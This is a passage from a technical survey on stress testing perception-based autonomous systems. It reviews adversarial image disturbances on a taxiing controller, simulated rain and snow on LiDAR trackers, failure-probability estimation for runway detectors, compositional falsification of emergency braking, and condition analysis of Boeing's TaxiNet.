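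The argument depends on this particular set-up. The controller has one output and no memory, so an image can affect the run only through the rudder command. If the controller also operated the brakes, the image that turned the rudder furthest might not have the worst combined effect. And if pixels varied independently, the most likely way to produce a given command would be to change the influential pixels most, instead of changing every pixel up to the same bound.

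In practice, the search could choose from at most six bounds, and it also missed failures it could have found. Every set of choices with δmax = 0.035 includes full strength in both directions, so the searches with three, four and six choices could have returned the 21-image failure, which scores −147.9. They returned lower-scoring failures instead, at −215.9, −213.9 and −249.5. The score of −215.9 for three choices is consistent with 30 full-strength disturbances and five undisturbed images.

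Julian and colleagues explain that with more choices, tree search spends more of its search on weak disturbances, which are less likely to cause a failure. They conclude that deep Q-learning works better with larger sets of choices, and with six choices it found a more likely failure than tree search did. However, the table has only one result for each setting, and deep Q-learning did worse with four choices than with two.

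### Is it a black-box method?

The simulator is a black box in this experiment, but Marabou requires all of the controller network's weights. Julian and colleagues also restrict the method to networks whose layers are piecewise linear, such as those built from ReLUs. The method could not be used on a controller supplied only as a compiled program, which is how Lee and colleagues received their collision avoidance software.

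Some researchers use the term "black box" more strictly, even for the simulator. Koren and Kochenderfer redesigned their search algorithm because the earlier version read the simulator's internal state, which they regarded as breaking the black-box assumption. The newer version uses its own past disturbances instead.

A tester without the weights can train a second policy to disturb the observations directly, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). This works less well on images, where the second policy has to choose a value for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a method that divides the work much as Julian and colleagues do. A learned "director" decides how the tested policy's action should change, and an "actor" with access to that policy's weights computes a disturbance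 that produces the change.

They tested both on a policy that plays the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and the policy normally scored 21. Each attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the same amount of training as the director, the method without access to the weights lowered the score only to 20. An attack that used the weights but did not plan ahead lowered it to −10, and the director and actor lowered it to −21. Access to the weights mattered less when the observations contained few numbers. On a simulated running robot that observes only 17 numbers, the method without access to the weights lowered the score more than the director and actor did.

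Sun and colleagues search for the disturbance that gives the lowest reward within a fixed limit, without considering how likely it is. Their actor solves its problem only approximately. Its approximate solutions are enough to cause failures, but they prove nothing about the disturbances it did not find.

A tester who wants such a proof for each image on a larger network than the taxi controller's can replace Marabou with a newer verifier, because the parallel search requires only yes-or-no answers. Marabou came second in the 2023 edition of an annual verifier competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, and Marabou is not on the list. The verifier's speed still limits the size of the network, since every new state in the search tree requires its own series of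 queries.

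## How is perception stress tested outside the control loop?

Many studies test the perception software alone. They alter recorded or rendered sensor data, run the software on it and compare its output with the true positions of the objects. No controller acts on the output, so it doesn't affect the vehicle's path. Julian and colleagues, by contrast, had to simulate the aircraft taxiing to find out what effect each disturbed image had.

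Testing perception outside the control loop does not require a controller or a model of the vehicle's motion. The tester can also use real recordings, whereas in closed loop a car that brakes early would see views that no camera recorded. The tester can repeat one scene under many kinds of weather, which is hard to do with real vehicles. *PASS* (2026), which presents a simulator for aircraft approaches, notes that flight tests cannot freely introduce bad visibility or rare failures, or reproduce them systematically.

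When perception software is tested on recordings, the tester has to define failure without seeing whether the vehicle would crash. If the limit is a position error of 2 m, software that places a parked car 1.5 m too far left passes, even if that puts the car in the vehicle's lane. Software that loses track of a car driving away fails, even though that error is less likely to cause a crash. A recording also cannot show whether a vehicle that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there would recover or be hit from behind.

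Comparing detection distance with stopping distance gives some idea of how perception failures could affect driving. In one scenario in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a car approaches a partly hidden stop sign at 30 mph. At 25.55 m, the distance the car needs to stop, the detector still hasn't reached the required confidence. But according to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), most work on bad weather covers only tasks such as detection and leaves the effect on later decisions largely unexplored.

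### Rain added to recorded LiDAR scans

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to three programs that run in sequence. PointPillars, a neural network, detects objects in LiDAR scans. AB3DMOT links the detections into tracks, and CoverNet, another network, predicts where each tracked vehicle will go. They tested on 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from the nuScenes recordings.

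Here AST looks for failures in the software's estimate of a system's state, although it usually looks for ways to drive the true state into a failure. At each step, the search picks a random seed, a weather simulator called LISA uses the seed to add rain to the recorded scan, and the software updates its tracks. LISA can also simulate fog and snow, but the large experiment used only rain.

A tracking failure occurs when a vehicle's estimated position is more than 2 m off or the software loses track of the vehicle. A prediction failure occurs when CoverNet's five most confident predictions all end more than 15 m from where the vehicle went. Failures that also happen without rain do not count.

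The solver is a Monte Carlo tree search with up to 2,000 iterations per scene. Because there are so many possible seeds, it limits the number of branches at each node. Delecki and colleagues compared it with random search, given the same number of iterations, and with Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an attack that uses the detector's internal features to find and remove the most important LiDAR points.

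| Search | Rain rate (mm/h) | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Observations up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | no rain | Tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| AST | 20–40 | Tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random | 20–40 | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| AST | 5–15 | Tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random | 5–15 | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
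| AST | 5–15 | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |
| Random | 5–15 | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |

The percentages are the share of scenes in which the search found at least one failure, even if nearly all of its attempts ended safely. They do not estimate the chance that the software fails in rain. In the prediction experiment, AST also found failures that were more likely to occur than those random search found.

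ISO found failures in the most scenes, but it removed an average of 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle. The published figure for AST in heavy rain is 0.0406%, about 200 times lower. The rain altered 4.1% of the points in the whole scan, so the published figure may be a fraction printed in a column of percentages. If so, it should read 4.06%, about half the ISO figure.

ISO found no prediction failures, since the software cannot predict a path for a vehicle it has not detected. ISO was also the slowest method, at 200 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, compared with 90 for AST and 60 for random search.

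### Why the order of the errors matters

AB3DMOT uses a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's current position from its previous estimated position and velocity, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the new detection. An error in one scan therefore also affects later estimates.

Suppose a tracker gets a detection every half second. It corrects its position estimate by half the difference between detection and prediction, and its velocity estimate by 0.4 m/s for each metre of difference. A car ahead drives perfectly straight, but three successive detections are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m too far right. The tracker then estimates that the car is drifting right at 0.7 m/s. If a predictor simply extends this track for six seconds, it puts the car 5.4 m too far right. With the same three errors in the opposite order, the predicted position is only 2.4 m off. (The numbers are invented.)

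If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, both orders are equally likely. A test that scores each scan separately would give both the same score, although one order looks much more like a lane change.

Delecki and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a scene where the recording car waits at a traffic light and the vehicle to its left starts driving straight ahead. Simulated rain distorts the detections so that the vehicle seems to be turning right. CoverNet then predicts that it will cut in front, which could make a self-driving car brake hard unnecessarily.

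Planning over several scans can also find milder disturbances that cause failures. In the simpler experiment, where points on one chosen vehicle disappear at random, AST removed no points from the early scans and then removed 15 from the vehicle's front in a single scan. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading flipped by almost 180°, and the software predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. ISO removed 112 points, including some from every scan, so the vehicle was never detected. Each missing point makes a failure nine times less likely, so the failure AST found is more than 10⁹² times as likely as the one ISO found.

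### Simulated weather and real weather

*Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used LISA to test five newer trackers, which follow one object through a series of scans. On cars in the KITTI driving recordings, simulated rain and snow cut the trackers' success score by 34–43%. This score measures how well the estimated box overlaps the true one.

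The intensity of the rain made little difference. One tracker, MMTrack, scored 67.4 in clear weather, 43.3 in the lightest simulated rain and 42.3 in the heaviest. In the 2022 study, random search similarly found failures in 22.1% of scenes in lighter rain and 25.1% in heavier rain. Either light rain is enough to cause most of the loss in performance, or LISA's settings do not reproduce how real rain worsens. A tester therefore cannot assume that software that fails in simulated rain of 10 mm/h would also fail in real rain of 10 mm/h.

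Zhao and colleagues also tested trackers in real snow, using recordings from Canadian winters. They found no clear trend in performance as snowfall increased, which is another reason for caution. MBPTrack, for example, scored 35.8 on cars in light snow, 45.8 in heavy snow and 41.6 in extreme snow.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that detection improved as snowfall grew heavier, in two sets of recordings and for five detectors, including PointPillars. Filtering out the falling snowflakes improved average precision by 6.72% in the snowier set, so the flakes were hurting detection. But even after filtering, the detectors did better on the recordings with heavier snow.

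The likely reason is that cars in heavier snow returned more LiDAR points. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 in one set and 0.73 in the other. Yang and Bos attribute this to snow on the cars, which makes them larger and reflects laser light back from more angles than smooth paint does. The recordings show different cars in different places, so other differences may contribute. However, distance showed no significant trend in the snowier set.

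Snow simulators mostly model the flakes in the air and leave out the snow on cars. A failure search that uses one would therefore test the detector in conditions that differ from real snow in a way that affects detection. This shows that a physics-based simulator can still omit the most important effect, but it does not contradict the 2022 results, which concern rain.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) adds ten levels of artificial fog to images of drones. Detection accuracy falls by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog. Most of the loss occurs in light to moderate fog, so a test with only clear and very foggy images would miss the narrow range where the detector becomes unreliable.

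### A failure probability for a runway detector

When only a few numbers describe the conditions, a tester can map where a detector fails instead of searching for one likely failure. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They varied the angle of the approach path from 1° to 7° and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and rendered each view in X-Plane. A test failed if the network did not detect the runway.

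An operating model p(x) describes how likely each combination x of angle and distance is. The angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°. The distance follows half of a bell curve that peaks at the runway, because detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer.

The method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model predicts the failure probability f(x) at untested points, along with an uncertainty σ(x) that grows with distance from the nearest tests. Each round t uses the model to choose three new test points:

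- To explore, it picks the point with the largest σ(x) × p(x)^(1/ct), where c is a constant.
- To refine the boundary between success and failure, it picks the point with the largest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] × p(x)^(1/ct). The product f(1 − f) is largest at f = 0.5, where the model is undecided.
- To sample failures, it draws a point at random from the region where the model predicts failure, in proportion to p(x).

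The exponent 1/ct shrinks each round, so the search starts in likely conditions and later covers unlikely ones. After 90 tests on a problem with two separate failure regions, using all three rules gave an average error of 3.6% in the failure probability, compared with 94% for boundary refinement alone.

After 333 rounds, or 999 images, the runway detector had failed 571 times. This 57% failure rate depends on which images the search selected. To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues evaluated the fitted model at 250,000 grid points and divided the total p(x) of the points with predicted failures by the total p(x) of all points. The result was 0.0058, or about one image in 170. At that rate, 999 random images would have contained only about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

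The true failure probability is unknown, but on an artificial problem with a similarly shaped failure region, the method's estimate was off by only 0.7% after 999 tests. It would also be practical to check the estimate directly by testing 10,000 random images, which should contain about 58 failures and give an independent estimate with a relative standard error of about 13%.

Moss and colleagues emphasize that the result depends largely on the operating model. If a detector failed on every approach steeper than 4.3°, increasing the standard deviation of the approach angle from 0.5° to 0.75° would raise the detector's failure probability from about 0.5% to about 4.2%.

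The estimate is also a probability per image, not per landing. If the detector failed at every distance on unusually steep approaches, about 0.6% of landings would have no runway detection. The estimate would be about the same if the detector failed at every approach angle, but only over a 14 m stretch close to the runway. Every landing would then have a detection gap, which would last a quarter of a second for an aircraft flying at 60 m/s.

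### Newer maps of weather and landing failures

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process to map the weather in which a vehicle detector meets a required accuracy. They edit KITTI images to add, for example, nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain, which gives 729 combinations. The search chooses each test to reduce the expected uncertainty over the whole grid. It stopped after 69 tests on average, and in 188 of 190 runs it misjudged at most 5% of the passing combinations and at most 5% of the failing ones.

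One detector's map does not reliably apply to another. Using another detector's map raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%. In one mix of fog and darkness, the detector that scored best in clear weather was the only one of three to miss the requirement. Unlike Moss and colleagues, Li and colleagues assign no probabilities to the weather, so their maps do not give a failure rate. They also do not establish whether the maps hold for natural weather on new routes.

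Recent landing benchmarks mostly exclude bad weather. *LARD 2.0*, by Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), contains about 110,000 runway images from five sources. All show good conditions, partly because some of the sources cannot render other conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also restricts its runway detector to clear daylight.

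In the LARD 2.0 results, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Runways in X-Plane evidently look different enough to affect detection, so the 2023 estimate of failure probability, which was measured there, may not hold for a real camera. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe test points and comparing the detector's outputs.

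Theau and Ducoffe (2026) test more of the landing software in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. A network finds the runway's corners, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. Their search rotates each image, as if the aircraft were banking, and changes its contrast. They count a position error above 1,000 m as a failure and treat a missed runway as an error of 5,000 m.

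A search that repeatedly divides the range of rotations and contrasts found more failures than a gradient-based search, which often did worse than random sampling. Within about 2,600 m of the runway, rotations of up to about 15° were enough to make 90% of images fail. But LARD 2.0 allows at most 10° of roll in the last 2,500 m, so some of these failures occur outside the conditions such a system is meant to work in.

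The search also narrowed the worst rotations to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds. This does not prove that the rest of the range is safe. The theory behind the search assumes that the error changes continuously, but the error jumps when the network misses the runway.

Theau and Ducoffe treat each image separately and leave video to future work. In flight, a huge error in one image may do no harm if the system rejects it. The run-time check in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) is designed to reject such errors. A much smaller error that persists could pass such a check and pull the aircraft off its path. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a method that links perception errors to the behavior of the whole system.

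## Which perception errors cause a system failure?

Compositional falsification links perception errors to system failures by analysing the perception software and the rest of the system separately, then running them together. Dreossi and colleagues developed it for systems that contain a classifier, a network that gives each image one of a few labels, such as "car" or "no car". In their main example, a driving scenario is defined by two numbers, the starting speed and the distance to an obstacle, while each camera image contains 1.8 million numbers. The method searches combinations of speed and distance first, then uses the result to decide which images to examine.

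### The region of uncertainty

The search works as follows:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right. Simulate scenarios across the whole range and call the safe ones U⁺.
2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, and call the safe scenarios U⁻.
3. Remove U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the images that belong to these scenarios for ones that the real classifier misreads.
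5. Run the complete system, with the real classifier, on those scenarios and images. Any run with a negative robustness value is a counterexample.
6. If no run fails, update the region and return to step 4, until a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Steps 1 and 2 need no images because the simulator can produce a right or wrong answer from the obstacle's true position.

The algorithm removes any scenario that is safe in both steps from the search, on the assumption that classifier errors do no harm there. If a scenario ends in a crash even with perfect perception, the algorithm immediately reports it as a failure, because the cause must lie elsewhere in the system. The region's boundaries are approximate because Breach, the falsification tool that Dreossi and colleagues used, estimates each safe set from a sample of simulations.

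### Three numbers for each image

Dreossi and colleagues make step 4 manageable by generating their images from three parameters. They start with a picture of a two-lane desert road and add a car. The parameters, each between 0 and 1, are the car's lateral position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close to the camera, in a dark picture, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away, in a bright one. Judging by the published examples, the second parameter is the distance in metres divided by 200.

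The researchers picked 1,000 points with a lattice sequence, which covers a space more evenly than random sampling, and ran two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on the corresponding pictures. Both had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Interpolating between the results gives a map of where each network tends to miss the car.

The map disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7% of 300 further pictures and with Inception-v3 on 17.3%, although Inception-v3 was the better classifier. Errors in the map can cause the method to miss an image that the network misclassifies, but they cannot produce a false counterexample, because step 5 uses the real network.

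### Emergency braking

The test car has an automatic emergency braking system and approaches a stationary car. It starts up to 60 m away, at up to 40 mph. The distance between the cars must stay above zero, so the robustness value is the smallest distance during the run, in metres.

Radar measures the distance exactly, but only up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera and enters a warning mode when it detects an obstacle. The region of uncertainty therefore includes only runs that start at least 30 m from the obstacle. These correspond to distance parameters between 0.15 and 0.3, so only about 150 of the 1,000 sampled pictures are relevant. Sampling only this range could cover it almost seven times as densely with the same number of pictures.

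The map shows AlexNet missing cars near the middle of the road in dim pictures. Dreossi and colleagues ran the complete system with images of this kind:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Classifier's reading | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Wrong | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Wrong | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | Wrong | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | Wrong | +9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | Wrong | +7.40 |
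| 25 | 45 | Wrong | +7.67 |
| 27 | 45 | Right (obstacle moved to the right) | +9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Right (obstacle moved to the left) | +12.41 |

In the first three runs, the car hits the obstacle. (The values are so low because the simulated car evidently keeps going after the collision.) In the next three runs, the error is harmless, and the car stays at least 7 m from the obstacle.

The last two runs repeat starting conditions that led to collisions, but with the obstacle moved sideways so that AlexNet recognises it. The braking system uses only speeds and the distance ahead, so the sideways move can affect the run only through the classifier. Both runs are safe, which is good evidence that the misread images caused the original collisions.

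Speed and distance alone do not show which errors are harmful. With a misread image, the car avoids a collision from 24 mph and 35 m but not from 25 mph and 40 m. There are also no near misses in these runs, since the car either stays at least 7 m from the obstacle or ends up more than 23 m past it. Results like these would give little help to a search guided by falling robustness values, which is one advantage of looking for misread images first.

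The failures also depend on the braking logic. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop within 30 m by braking fairly gently, at 2.1 m/s². Unless the car speeds up first, the radar should therefore leave enough room to prevent the first collision in the table, even if the camera never detects the obstacle. Better braking logic might make the same perception error harmless.

Inception-v3 missed a car 4.88 m away, well within radar range, but this error does not determine whether the system fails. From that distance, the test car crashes at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, even when the classifier is right. Stopping from 4 mph within 4.88 m takes a deceleration of only about 0.33 m/s², so the problem lies in the braking system or the vehicle model.

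These runs pair each start with a single image. At 25 mph, a car takes about 0.9 seconds to get from 40 m to 30 m, and a camera taking ten images per second would record about nine in that time. One correct reading among them might be enough to trigger the warning, so the results are best read as the effect of an error that persists from image to image.

### A 95%-accurate cow detector

The second experiment uses the Udacity driving simulator, where a car follows a fixed route and should brake for a cow on the road. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small classifier on 800 images, and it was 95% accurate on 200 test images. They searched the images directly, without using the always-right and always-wrong replacements. They varied the cow's lateral position (up to 4 m either way), its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel.

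The search found one cluster of misread images and one isolated case. In most simulations with such images, the car hit the cow.

An accuracy of 95% gives little protection when errors persist from one image to the next. The cow's position, its rotation and the colour of the light can stay the same throughout an approach. If that combination falls in the cluster of errors, the car may misread every image. The experiment did not measure how often this would happen with real cows.

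### Can a mixture of right and wrong answers be worse?

If the camera takes 20 images during a run, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and steps 1 and 2 of the search test only two of them.

Suppose a car starts from rest on a motorway with a lorry behind it and an empty road ahead. An always-right classifier never reports an obstacle, and the drive is safe. An always-wrong classifier reports one in every image, so the car never moves and nothing hits it. But a single false alarm at full speed could make the car brake hard in front of the lorry. The search would skip this scenario because it is safe with both replacement classifiers.

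Repeatedly changing an object's label can also destroy information that a constant wrong label would preserve. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software switched her label between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object" for about five seconds. After each switch, it treated her as a new object and lost her earlier path, so it could not predict the likely collision.

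Perception was not the only cause. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video and that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

This weakness makes compositional falsification miss failures, but it does not affect the counterexamples from step 5, which come from runs of the complete system. A tester can avoid the problem by skipping step 2 and searching all of U⁺, which Dreossi and colleagues allow, but must then examine more images.

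A similar problem affects the failures the algorithm reports after step 1. A lucky false alarm might slow a car down in time, so perfect perception is not always the best case. These scenarios should also be rerun with the real classifier before anyone counts them as failures of the real system.

*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) examines a related assumption, that a car is safer the farther it is from an obstacle. This can be false, because a detector may work better at close range. The paper uses the assumption to remove supposedly safer outcomes from a model of emergency braking, which made calculating the probability of safety about ten times faster. A cautious estimate is guaranteed only if the assumption holds, but the simplified model never overestimated safety in the experiments, even though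 the assumption failed in some states.

### What a proof would need

Dreossi and colleagues chose the image parameters by hand, so their search misses errors caused by anything else, such as a shadow across the road. They also defined by hand how a distance in the simulation corresponds to a position in the image.

All three collisions in the braking example involve a dim picture of a car in the middle of a two-lane road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have seen too few such cars in training. An engineer could try to fix that gap, but the method, like the searches over starting conditions, does not estimate how likely a failure is.

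They also say that turning the method into a proof of safety requires a verifier that can prove properties of the two simplified systems. It also requires a systematic procedure that covers the entire region of uncertainty, which sampling 1,000 images does not do.

A sound proof would also need a stronger version of step 2, in which the classifier may give either answer at any moment. A scenario that is safe under this condition is safe whatever the real classifier does. For the remaining scenarios, the proof would have to cover every image the camera might record, or rely on a perception contract, a formal specification of how accurate perception must be in each state.

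### Errors with a size and a direction

Many perception networks estimate a number, such as a position or an angle, so their errors can take many values. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, measure the risk ρ(s, ε) of making an error ε in state s. This is the cost that follows from the error, assuming that later errors come from a chosen distribution. The parameter α sets how cautious the measure is. At α = 0 it is the average cost, and at α = 1 it is the cost under the worst possible sequence of later errors. That sequence can include both correct and incorrect estimates, within the range of errors that the tester allows.

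Two errors of the same size can carry very different risks. In one example, a controller must balance a pendulum that is leaning 0.2 radians to one side. If the network estimates the angle as 0.4 radians, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the centre. If the estimate is 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

Corso and colleagues then calculate how much perception matters in each state:

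w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0).

The weight measures how much a perception error affects whether the system fails, so it works like a graded region of uncertainty. It is low where the system will fail whatever the network outputs, or where the system can tolerate any error. It is high where an accurate estimate would prevent a failure and a bad one would cause it.

The weights can guide the choice of training states. With only 50 training images, a network trained on randomly chosen states kept the pendulum up for 152 time steps on average, while one trained on states chosen by weight kept it up for the full 500 steps in every trial.

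Another test used a camera system that detects other aircraft, in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision without an avoidance manoeuvre. States with just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft had the highest weights. Choosing training images by weight reduced near collisions by 33%, and also adding the risk to the training objective brought the reduction to 37%.

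The aircraft study ignores false alarms, on the grounds that they do not affect collision risk. That is reasonable with only one other aircraft, but in busy airspace an unnecessary climb could bring the aircraft close to a third. The method also assumes that each error depends only on the current state, which excludes software that combines several images into a track.

For continuous outputs, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the states from which the closed loop will fail, then collects the images the controller receives in those states. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) determines how good an aircraft detector must be to keep the collision risk acceptable. It describes a detector by its field of view and two numbers that set how the chance of detection falls with distance.

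### Ranking recorded errors by the braking they would require

Running the complete system is slow, and sometimes a tester has only recordings. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) ranks recorded errors with simple formulas for braking. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment to avoid it. For a false detection, the score is the average braking it would call for, multiplied by how long it lasts.

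Between 65% and 93% of the errors in the two sets of recordings fell below the thresholds for a critical error. Ranking perception systems by their number of errors can also put them in the wrong order. On the nuScenes recordings, the detector CenterPoint reported more non-existent cars than AB3DMOT did (40,172 compared with 36,239), but fewer of these errors were critical (3,468 compared with 4,816).

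These scores can be badly wrong. Roughly 90% of the missed cars scored as critical on nuScenes were not in the test car's path, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and maps. The worst false detection scored a speed loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h), more than the top speed of any ordinary car. The formula gave this result because it keeps adding up braking while the recorded car drives on, whereas a car in a closed loop would slow down until it no longer needed to brake. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to investigate, and say that they cannot replace closed-loop tests.

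### When one sensor is right and another is wrong

A car with several sensors can crash even when one of them has measured the situation correctly. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2021) looks for such crashes in Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar data. It counts a fusion fault whenever the combined estimate is clearly wrong while at least one sensor is close to the truth. Many of these faults are harmless, for example when the vehicle ahead is far away.

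Their search changes the behaviour of other vehicles, the weather and the light, and favours runs with many fusion faults in which the car gets close to the vehicle ahead. To find out whether the fusion software caused a crash, they repeat the run but always use the sensor closest to the truth during the last 2.5 seconds before the impact. If the crash disappears, they blame the fusion software. They also removed random communication delays from the simulation, and all 200 earlier runs they repeated had the same outcome as before.

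They found more than 150 crashes of this kind. In one, the radar placed a cyclist 3.9 m ahead when the true distance was 2.9 m, but the camera did not recognise the cyclist with enough confidence. Following its rules, Openpilot then treated the road as empty, and the car hit the cyclist.

No real car could always pick the best sensor, because that requires knowing the truth. The repeated run shows only that correct information was available. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried a practical change, which combines the radar and camera data more evenly and keeps track of vehicles moving into the lane. It avoided 137 of 182 distinct crashes, but they tested it only on crashes they had already found, so it may cause others.

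A suitable rule for combining sensor measurements can make some perception errors provably harmless. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a braking system that takes the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a camera. Suppose the true distance is 40 m, the radar measures 40.5 m and the laser 39.6 m. If the camera measures 90 m, the median is 40.5 m, and if it measures 5 m, the median is 39.6 m. As long as any two sensors are accurate to within some limit, the median is too, however large the third sensor's errors are and however they change over time.

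Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. Both conditions hold in 35% of their scenarios. They wrote a computer-checked proof that the measured distance is accurate in these scenarios, and simulated only the other 65%. They note that most testing tools, including VerifAI, instead test the system as a whole. Researchers have also used VerifAI on taxiing aircraft.

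After eight hours, the combined method could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenarios. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a guarantee of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

The guarantee depends on the sensor specifications, assumed braking performance and the simulator. The "camera" in the braking example is the true distance plus a small random error, so the example contains no neural network. It shows how to combine proofs with tests, but gives little evidence of how often a real camera would fail in the untested conditions.

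### Dividing a journey into situations

The harm an error does also depends on where it happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives perception the same probability of failure in different driving situations. At high speed, failures reduce safety more on open roads than at intersections, while at low speed the reverse is true. The study recommends first improving perception for fast driving on open roads.

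Some recent methods therefore divide the analysis by situation instead of by component. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) uses simulations to estimate how likely a system is to meet its requirement, and contrasts this with component-level methods that search for counterexamples. Watson et al. (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate how the probability of an error builds up as a vehicle passes through a series of situations. They can bound this probability even when the order of the situations is not known in advance. They apply the method to models of a small self-driving car with LiDAR and of an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

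## Under which starting positions and viewing conditions do camera-based taxiing controllers fail?

To repair a taxiing controller or decide when to switch it off, an engineer needs to know which conditions make it fail. The pixel patterns that steered the Cessna off course don't help much because an operator cannot plan around them, so researchers have also described failures by conditions such as the time of day, the cloud cover and the aircraft's position on the runway. They did this by sampling complete runs and by computing maps of all the starting positions that end in failure.

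### Sampling hours, clouds and starting positions

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). TaxiNet's neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera's images, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing did not tell the testers at the University of California, Berkeley, which images it had used for training, so they could not know which conditions the training images lacked.

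The test scenes came from a short program in Scenic, a language for defining probability distributions over scenes. Six parameters varied: the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the time of day, the cloud type and the amount of rain. The program placed the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 2,000 m down the runway and up to 30° off course, and drew times uniformly at random between 6 am and 6 pm. A third of the runs had rain, always with a cloud type that can produce it. VerifAI, a testing toolkit, set up each scene in X-Plane, let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds and scored the run.

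Boeing's requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many runs started further away, Fremont and colleagues allowed 10 seconds to get there, after which the aircraft had to stay within the limit. If d is the distance from the centreline, the rules for robustness values give

ρ = max over t from 0 to 10 of [min over t′ from t to 30 of (1.5 − d(t′))].

Starting the inner minimum later never lowers it, so the maximum is always reached at t = 10. The score is therefore 1.5 m minus the largest distance from the centreline in the last 20 seconds. A largest distance of 0.4 m gives a score of 1.1, and 31.5 m gives −30.

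Random sampling alone found failures. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway entirely 9.1% of the time. Only a later experiment used the score to guide the sampling, with the cross-entropy method shifting the Scenic distribution towards failing runs. After about 1,200 runs with a retrained network, 79% of the starts were between 1,400 and 1,600 m down the runway, compared with 10% in the original program.

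### Tracing the causes

VerifAI stores the conditions and score of every run, so Fremont and colleagues could plot the score against each condition. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light is dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it. The airport map shows another runway crossing there, which obscures the painted lines.

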